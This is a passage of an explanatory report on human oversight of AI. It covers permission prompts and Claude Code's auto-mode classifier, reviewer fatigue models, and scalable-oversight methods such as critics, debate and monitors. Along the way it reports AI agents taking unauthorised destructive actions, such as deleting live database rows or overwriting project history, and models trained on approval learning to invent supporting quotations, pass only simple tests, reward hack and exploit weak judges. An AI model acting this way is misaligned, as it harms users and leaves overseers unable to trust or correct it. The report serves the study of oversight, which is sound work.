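Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. The research suggests that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They often fail to recognise bad advice, and their corrections can introduce new errors or biases.

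If so, the policies give false reassurance. A government can adopt a flawed system that the public would otherwise reject, because an official will supposedly catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

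A defender of the European rules can reply that they require more than a person's presence. Under Article 22, an organisation that relies on token review cannot successfully argue that a person made the decision. Pointing to its employees did not protect Uber, because the court asked what they had contributed. Such a rule can expose sham review as well as legitimise it. The evidence on reviewers is also less negative than Green's argument requires. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County recognised some faulty scores, and processing cases by hand at least limits how many wrong decisions an agency can issue in a week.

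The reply is legally sound, but it depends on somebody investigating. Drivers had to sue before a court examined Uber's review. The GDPR had applied for seven years when the Dutch authority told the tax office to find out whether its human checks were meaningful. Until someone investigates, people who read "human intervention: yes" on a form get the reassurance that Green describes.

Green's demand for evidence in advance would address this weakness if the evidence covers the review process an agency will actually use. Britain's tax authority piloted its child benefit checks but dropped the initial payroll check for the national rollout. The pilot's results could not justify the changed process, so Green's rule would have required the authority to test it again.

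## Approving the actions of AI agents

Some users of AI agents, like officials who review machine-flagged violations, now spend their working day confirming what a machine proposes. An *AI agent* is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line. Some of those steps can delete files or send private data to strangers, so many agents pause and show a *permission prompt*, which asks the user to approve the next action. Much of the data on how people answer these prompts comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

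### How a permission prompt differs from a flag

An official who confirms a flagged violation punishes somebody, while a user who approves an AI agent's permission prompt lets an action go ahead. The prompt also tends to appear because of the type of action, whether or not software has judged that particular action dangerous.

| | Flag in enforcement | Permission prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | A case that software considers suspicious | The agent's next action, often with no judgement attached |
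| Effect of approval | A fine, debt or other sanction | The action runs |
| Effect of refusal | The person goes free | The agent tries another way or stops |
| Who pays for a careless approval | The person flagged | Usually the user or the user's employer |
| Later correction | Objection or appeal | Undoing the action, if that is possible |

The quantities used for flags also apply to agents' actions, with small changes. Here *f* is the share of prompts that concern a harmful action, *d* is the share of harmful actions the user refuses, and *r* is the share of harmless actions the user refuses.

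Habit probably explains careless approval of an agent's actions better than automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. In enforcement, a reviewer with this bias will confirm a wrong flag. Most permission prompts, however, carry no warning, and if one did, a user who trusted it too much would refuse the action. After hundreds of harmless prompts, approving becomes automatic, and a user may click before reading the prompt that matters. Dangerous actions are also rare, and people tend to miss rare things.

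Users may also approve actions because they trust the agent not to propose anything destructive, which is closer to complacency than to habit. An agency or company that wants to fix the problem needs to know which of the two is the cause, because fewer routine prompts should help with habit but may do little for someone who thinks the agent never makes mistakes.

### What Claude Code users approve

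Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic did not explain the increase.

As with flags, a high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping. Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. They are evidently willing to say no to the agent, at least when they can see its overall plan.

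A user who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't show that the user detected a danger. But a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people find it easier to judge the direction of a task than the risk of a command. When asked why they interrupt an agent while it works, about 65% said they did so because it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

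In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or other worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look (70%) than those who had not (43%). This difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for heavier use of agents.

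Volunteers reported their own behaviour, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of risky action without careful checking.

Many Claude Code users have stopped seeing most permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic added that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

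The 97% therefore applies only to the prompts that people had not switched off. A traffic officer has no setting that confirms all future flags, and the nearest equivalent in enforcement is probably the batch denials that former employees described at Cigna.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic also measured detection directly by planting dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded the answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about.

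Anthropic then ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases in which the two disagreed. The other cells in this table were calculated from those figures by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
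|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the 13.6% could be off by chance by only about two percentage points either way. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. If an action ran only when both the classifier and the tester allowed it, detection would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that the classifier misses are apparently also harder for people to spot.

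Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in the session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's results did not change with session length.

The decline in detection looks like growing habit or fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Testers who clicked quickly would have got through more prompts, and if they were also less careful, detection would fall with the number of prompts even if nobody's attention faded. Anthropic did not report how it chose where to place the command or how many testers saw it late.

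#### Nothing of their own to lose

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so some may have approved the command because they correctly reasoned that it could not hurt anyone. A developer whose own database is at risk would presumably check more carefully. But people who know they are being watched may also check more carefully, and these testers still approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

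Anthropic had a reason to want this result, because it promoted auto mode as a way to let Claude work unattended for longer and made it the default on several of its plans a week after announcing the study. The gap between 14% and 89% is too wide to dismiss on those grounds alone. But the post does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was.

#### How often the classifier blocks safe commands

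The 89% means little without *r*, here the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks, and the August post does not give it.

The March post covers an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

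| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more harmful actions. Because the miss rate is estimated from only 52 harmful actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful. If the classifier detects 89% of the harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, it stops 89 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. Users who refuse 3% of the prompts would refuse 3,000 actions, at most 100 of them harmful. In this rough comparison, the classifier's low false alarm rate makes its result more impressive, though its detection and false alarm rates come from different versions and data. Many of the users' refusals also aren't mistakes, because people can decline a safe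 command they don't want.

Wrongly blocking an AI agent's action does fairly little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. An official who wrongly rejects a flag, by contrast, lets an offender off for good.

The comparison also depends on the reviewer. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully examines every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The August study measured how people typically click when asked to approve actions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

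### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

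These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

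Users also chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. Auto mode sessions tend to be longer, which gives more opportunities for something to go wrong and could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The production data are consistent with the experiment but add only modest support.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the main claim easy to believe because he thought asking people to click "OK" every few steps was never going to make agents behave safely. He pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation, especially of auto mode's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

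Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test how well auto mode resists attacks. None of 720 attacks on three Claude models succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves, and the test is little evidence of what the classifier adds.

### When people can understand the request

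People did far better in the closest thing to an independent replication, which gave them a much easier task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's request and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

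One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They stopped 59.6% of the unauthorised actions, over four times the rate in Anthropic's study, and refused only about 6% of the necessary ones. Nothing real was at stake here either, so the lack of consequences cannot fully explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly.

Several other differences might explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Unauthorised actions were common, making up 39% of the prompts. There were only 18 prompts, and the participants had no coding task competing for their attention. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes, but a designer could easily change how prompts describe actions.

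The 59.6% figure also depends on what counts as unauthorised. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many people would find helpful. Excluding that call, participants stopped 68% of the unauthorised actions.

Programmers often get much less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt had not given the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both problems. An approval prompt typically shows a command but not its effect on files. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

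More time does not help a reviewer when nothing on the screen reveals the problem, as with the Dutch parking photographs. Willison described a package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The program that downloads them is malicious. He was not sure that any version of auto mode could catch this, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

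### A reviewer who tires

If people catch less as prompts accumulate, every harmless prompt has a hidden cost, because it makes the reviewer worse at the ones that follow. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this effect. Software gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer, who stops a dangerous action with probability

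*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has handled and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Turan's *r*(ℓ) is a detection rate, unlike the plain *r* used above for refused harmless actions. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th action. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per action, reaching 50% at the 50th and its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

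Turan applied the model to 125 actions, 83 of them labelled dangerous, and varied the threshold. Dangerous actions can get through either because the software never sends them to the reviewer or because the tired reviewer approves them. Sending the reviewer more actions reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second.

| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
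|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a review capacity of 25, sending all actions for human review is less safe than sending 64% of them, because it lets through 57% of the dangerous actions instead of 42%.

Filtering the queue with software helps only if the software leaves out mostly harmless actions. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions catches about 48% of the dangerous ones. If the software drops 45 actions at random, the reviewer is less tired on average but catches only 41% of the dangerous actions, because about a third of them never reach the reviewer. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model would have stopped one in five of those.

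#### Fatigue is an assumption

Turan modeled reviewer fatigue with a formula rather than measuring it. In the formula, reviewers get steadily worse after a fixed number of cases, so the benefit of sending them fewer cases follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. The formula also leaves out recovery, although a real reviewer might do better after a break. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary use, and one person decided which ones counted as dangerous.

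In one group of Yan's experiment, a model let eight of the 18 actions run automatically, so participants saw only ten prompts, including all seven unauthorised actions. They stopped 53.9% of the unauthorised actions, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 prompts. Seeing fewer prompts therefore showed no benefit, but this doesn't contradict Turan's model, because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone when the model's capacity is set to 25.

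Results from Anthropic's testers offer a rough check on the shape of the curve in Turan's model. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, roughly 30% of its starting level. In the model, with a capacity of 25, detection eventually falls to 20% of its starting level. If the testers' decline was real, the shape the model assumes is not absurd.

Turan's starting level is much less realistic. The fresh reviewer never misses anything, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

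#### Starting from 17%

Suppose a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions, and this rate declines in the same proportion as in Turan's model. Because only the reviewer can stop an action in that model, every detection rate falls to 17% of its original value. With a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer 64% of actions catches about 10% of the dangerous ones instead of 58%, and sending every action catches about 7% instead of 43%.

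The best share of actions to send to the reviewer is still 64%, but choosing it gains less than three percentage points, down from 15. Improving the reviewer's detection rate would help more. If better prompts doubled a fresh reviewer's rate to 34%, the reviewer would catch about 15% of the danger even if every action were sent for review.

When the reviewer is this weak, what the software does with an action it flags as dangerous also matters a great deal. Turan's software can only allow an action or ask for approval. Anthropic's classifier can block an action, and it blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands. If it had instead passed those 937 to the testers, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have stopped 137, or 13% of all the planted commands.

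That calculation is probably too pessimistic about people. They would pay more attention to a rare prompt with a warning than to one more prompt in a long series. The warning would also make the permission prompt similar to a flag, except that people who trusted the machine too much would wrongly refuse actions, which is the safer mistake.

### Choosing what to send to a person

A natural response is to save people's attention for the actions where it matters most. If an action has a probability *p* of being harmful and would then cause a loss *H*, and reviewers catch a fraction *d* of harmful actions, reviewing it prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *H*. At a detection rate of 17%, reviewing a file read with a one in 10,000 chance of a $1,000 loss is worth less than two cents. Reviewing a change to a live database with a one in 100 chance of a $100,000 loss is worth $170. These probabilities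 and losses are invented, but they show why a few seconds of a programmer's time can be well spent on the database change and wasted on the file read.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend that automated rules handle low-risk actions that can be undone. People would decide on actions that are irreversible, have a large impact, affect outsiders or are unfamiliar, and on those where the software's confidence is low.

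Auto mode sorts actions in a similar way before any reach the classifier. It allows tools that can only read and search to run without a check. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier copies. The classifier checks everything else.

Sorting actions by type lets some unauthorised changes through. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in the spring with deliberately vague instructions, using 128 scenarios based on four routine maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old branches of a code project or cancelling a job on a server. Of the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised, largely because the agent made changes by editing files, which the classifier never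 checks.

The 81% is not comparable with the 11% of planted commands that auto mode missed in August, because those commands were meant to be plainly dangerous, while these scenarios depended on whether a vague request covered a particular action. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. Even so, a file edit can cancel a job just as a command can, so a sensible rule has to sort actions by their effect as well as by the tool that carries them out.

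#### Questions that only the user can answer

Human reviewers can also help when a user's instructions are vague. Anthropic examined the harmful actions that its classifier had missed and found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, but the classifier treated the request as permission.

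The user knows what they meant by the request, while the classifier has to infer it. A prompt that said "this will permanently delete 14 branches that your colleagues also use" would let the user judge whether they intended that result. If the prompt shows only the command, the user has to work out its effect, which the software can often do better.

Asking about a whole plan has the same advantage, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people use the opportunity. But approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it, so a person or an automated check still has to detect actions that depart from it.

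#### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also decide in advance which actions need their approval. Yan gave a third group of 35 participants four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information) and let them choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but this group stopped only 40% of the unauthorised actions, compared with about 60% among people who were asked about every action.

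After setting the rules, participants themselves approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that ran. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already made the important decisions, but Yan could not establish the reason. The approval rates are not strictly comparable between groups because participants saw only the prompts that their own rules produced.

Every action involving private information in the simulated day was unauthorised, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any authorised ones. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", though they could not have known this when they set the rule. How well "ask" protects private information depends on how well the person later answers the prompt. For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which would at least avoid adding more routine approvals.

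#### Limits on the number of prompts

Even a good sorting rule can produce more work than reviewers can handle, particularly when one person supervises several agents. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It should also track how long reviewers look at each request and how many planted errors they catch.

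They recommend measuring how much workload reduces detection by comparing what reviewers catch under normal conditions with what they catch when they have plenty of time. This would supply the curve that Turan had to assume. It would also help distinguish errors caused by fatigue from errors on prompts that nobody could have judged correctly, since extra time should reduce only the first kind.

Slowing down is easier here than in traffic enforcement, which has mailing deadlines, because most of an agent's actions can wait an hour. But waiting removes much of the reason for using an agent. Anthropic has instead taken people out of most individual approvals. By default, Claude Code now returns to manual approval only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user therefore starts receiving prompts just after the agent has repeatedly attempted something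 the classifier considers dangerous, when a reflexive approval is likely to do the most harm.

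## Human judgement of AI outputs in scalable oversight

A user who answers a permission prompt decides whether one action runs, but a person who judges a model's outputs for its developer can affect every later output, because the developer may train the model on those judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method, people rate a sample of answers. The developer trains a second model to predict the ratings, then adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the training will encourage more of it.

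Several proposals for scalable oversight give raters help from another AI.

### Critics, debates and monitors

A *critic* is a model that lists possible errors in an answer for the rater to consider before deciding. In a *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, often over several rounds, and a judge picks the winner. Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones when an equally able opponent can attack every weak point. A *monitor* checks what an AI writes or does and flags anything suspicious for a person to confirm or dismiss.

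A monitor that flags AI outputs for human review is most like a traffic camera, because the reviewer sees only what it flags. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful outputs and the reviewer confirms 80% of those, the system stops 72% of harmful outputs. The reviewer can clear harmless outputs that were flagged by mistake but cannot catch harmful ones that the monitor missed.

The quantities used for flags carry over to an assistant's verdicts. Here *f* is the share of the assistant's verdicts that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that the person corrects, and *r* is the share of right verdicts that the person replaces with wrong ones. The assistant alone is right in a share 1−*f* of cases, so the person improves the result only if

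*f* × *d* > (1−*f*) × *r*

If the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, *d* has to be more than four times *r*. If it is wrong 5% of the time, *d* has to be more than 19 times *r*. As assistants get better, a person who makes even a few mistakes will find it harder to add anything.

### A rater who always agrees

Suppose an assistant judges 1,000 answers and a rater would, without help, reach the verdicts in the second column.

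| Assistant's verdict | Rater's own verdict | Number of answers | Training label if the rater always agrees with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 200 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | Wrong |

A rater who always agrees with the assistant produces 800 right labels, the same number as the assistant alone. The developer could have trained on the assistant's verdicts directly and saved the rater's wages. The rater's own knowledge could raise the total to 900, but only through the 100 answers in the third row, and a rater who always agrees never uses it. The labels would still count as human feedback, so anybody who inspected the training data later might trust them too much.

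Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if an assistant "spoon-feeds" a rater the answer with a persuasive explanation, the rater might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater.

### Fact-checkers at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google (2025) measured how different kinds of help affect raters. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Specially trained raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, while raters recruited online and working without help averaged 75.1%.

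The raters did better than the AI where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of raters nine versions of the AI's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the same 280 sentences for three of the ten groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

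| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The fullest explanations improved accuracy most when the AI was right and reduced it most when the AI was wrong. They lowered *d* from 61% to about 45%. Raters also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence score without its reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, the drop was smaller and could be due to chance. Only search results and quotations clearly improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

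Raters took longer with every kind of help than without it, so haste does not explain the over-reliance well. They had also read several warnings that the AI could be mistaken. A bonus for reaching 80% accuracy, equal to their hourly pay, did not reduce the over-reliance either.

In a larger follow-up, Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of raters who saw only the search results and quotations, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, since this group included people from earlier experiments. When more practised raters did the task again, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations. Showing raters the full output, including the confidence score, now reduced their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

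### Answers trained to win approval

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained "critic" models at OpenAI to review code. Evaluators preferred the models' criticisms to those written by people in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but they sometimes reported errors that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the people mainly helped by removing false alarms.

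The critics in that study examined errors a model happened to make. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model to win approval. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each program. A pilot had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

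After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's work, although it was barely more often correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18 points. The model had learned to select or invent quotations that supported wrong answers, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

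This can happen even if the reviewer stays just as careful. In the following invented example, the reviewer treats each kind of answer the same way before and after training.

| Kind of answer | Share the reviewer approves | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, with an obvious error | 20% | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 80% | 10 | 30 |

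Approvals rise from 68 to 80 out of 100, while correct answers stay at 60. The detection rate falls from 65% to 35%. A developer who looked only at approvals would conclude that the model had improved.

A language model writes the answer that a reviewer judges, and often the argument for it. If its training rewards approval, that material can become more misleading over time. Traffic camera review does not have this problem. Queensland's software also learns from reviewers' decisions, but it only chooses which photographs to send and cannot change what they show.

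Wen and colleagues used models that were small even in 2024, and their evaluators worked under strict time limits, so the exact numbers probably do not carry over to current systems. The same cause is still present wherever a developer rewards a model for approval from reviewers who cannot fully check its answers.

### What later studies found

Giving people more time has not solved the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI was right most of the time but not always. In their second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They scored 73% to 74%, but accepting every AI answer would have scored 75%. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.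 The title refers to the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

An AI-written list of things to look up did not help the freelancers overall. In the first study, 192 people questioned a chatbot directly, and those who first read arguments for both possible answers caught more of its errors. Their overall accuracy was 73%, still slightly below the chatbot's 75%.

#### Debate

Experiments on debate are more encouraging, though they often compare it with a weak alternative. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single AI adviser. The adviser tended to increase their confidence whether or not they were correct.

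In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements on each of ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser did not help. The improvement is substantial, but guessing would score 50%. With roughly 100 people per experiment on average, the accuracy after debate is uncertain by about ten points either way, so it may be no better than guessing.

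The single adviser in that study argued for the false statement half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would also score 50%. Assistants in real use are usually right more often than that, so a person has to score well above 50% to improve on them. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, showing raters opposing arguments prevented over-reliance but did not make them more accurate. That debate had only one round, the AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and the raters had a lot to read.

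Debate may be more useful as a way of training models. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues gave the first evidence that debate training reduces *reward hacking* compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, found that debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker AI that judged them. An opponent that looks for errors seems to reduce reward hacking but not eliminate it.

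#### Suggested answers and completed subtasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, found that AI help can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while making people worse at correcting the AI. In the study, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, such as factual questions, possibly deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. One form of help showed raters three candidate answers from the model Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table gives results for a vote of three raters, with *r* calculated from the published figures.

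| Help | AI errors corrected (*d*) | Right AI answers replaced with wrong ones (*r*) | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 37% | 24% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 21% | 16% | 61.7% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 36% | 22% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 22% | 11% | 64.5% |

With either form of help, people made fewer mistakes where the AI was right but also corrected fewer of its errors. Unaided raters correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. That fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. This trade-off is bad for safety if missing one unsafe plan does more harm than several false alarms.

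Offering raters alternatives did not lead to much independent choice. In a test of deceptive answers, when Sonnet preferred a wrong candidate and another was correct, only 11% of the raters' choices among the candidates were correct. The subtask method also often left people little to do. On cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the changes. On some tasks, the assistants lacked the web search that the benchmark models had, so the advice people received may have differed from the benchmark models' answers.

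A person can critique an output instead of giving a verdict on it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes training a strong model on critiques from a weaker supervisor, on the grounds that criticising is easier than judging. Helpful critiques improved performance, but misleading ones could be worse than none, so someone still has to check whether the critic is right.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

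All these experiments treat the reviewer's ability as more or less fixed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent reduces that ability. When an agent does most of the work, its overseer gets less practice at the task and loses track of the details, which makes it harder to spot the rare mistake that matters. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation".

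A tired overseer may approve a plan because its explanation sounds fluent. If the developer counts that approval as a success in training, the training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs discourage careful reading, which leads to more careless approvals and more training that favours the same kind of output.

Some evidence supports the individual steps of the loop, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that training for approval can make errors harder to catch. Nobody has measured the whole loop in practice, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential one. Practice can also improve reviewers. The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind improved from 75.1% to 82.7% without help, although weaker raters may have dropped out in the meantime. But those raters were checking facts themselves, and an overseer who only watches an agent complete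 tasks might well lose skill instead.

This distinction supports the paper's proposal that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The paper also proposes breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and asking reviewers at important moments what evidence would change their minds. It recommends that organisations bar people from approving work if they benefit from its approval, and drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers get faster, disagree less or stop asking for more information, but acknowledges that this would be a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers might change their behaviour just to score well.

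The paper answers three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that evaluating a search result is much easier than following a plan with many steps while it runs, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Such plans are indeed harder to follow, but the evidence of lasting harm is weaker. It includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays.

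Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. The authors agree that these are necessary, but doubt that tired people will read them closely and warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The fact-checking results support that warning, since raters who saw the AI's reasoning alongside its verdict relied on the AI too much.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will not need human oversight. If developers align AI by training it on human approval, this objection is circular because it assumes that the approvals are sound. This reply is weaker against alignment methods that do not depend on approval, but according to the paper, nobody has yet demonstrated the advances those methods would require.

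### Five design choices

Developers who want a person's verdict to add something to the AI's can change when the person sees the AI's view, what else they see, and which cases they receive. The evidence for each choice is uneven.

#### Judging before seeing the verdict

Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking raters to record their own view first, which should reduce anchoring. Shi and colleagues list this as future work, so their results do not show whether it works.

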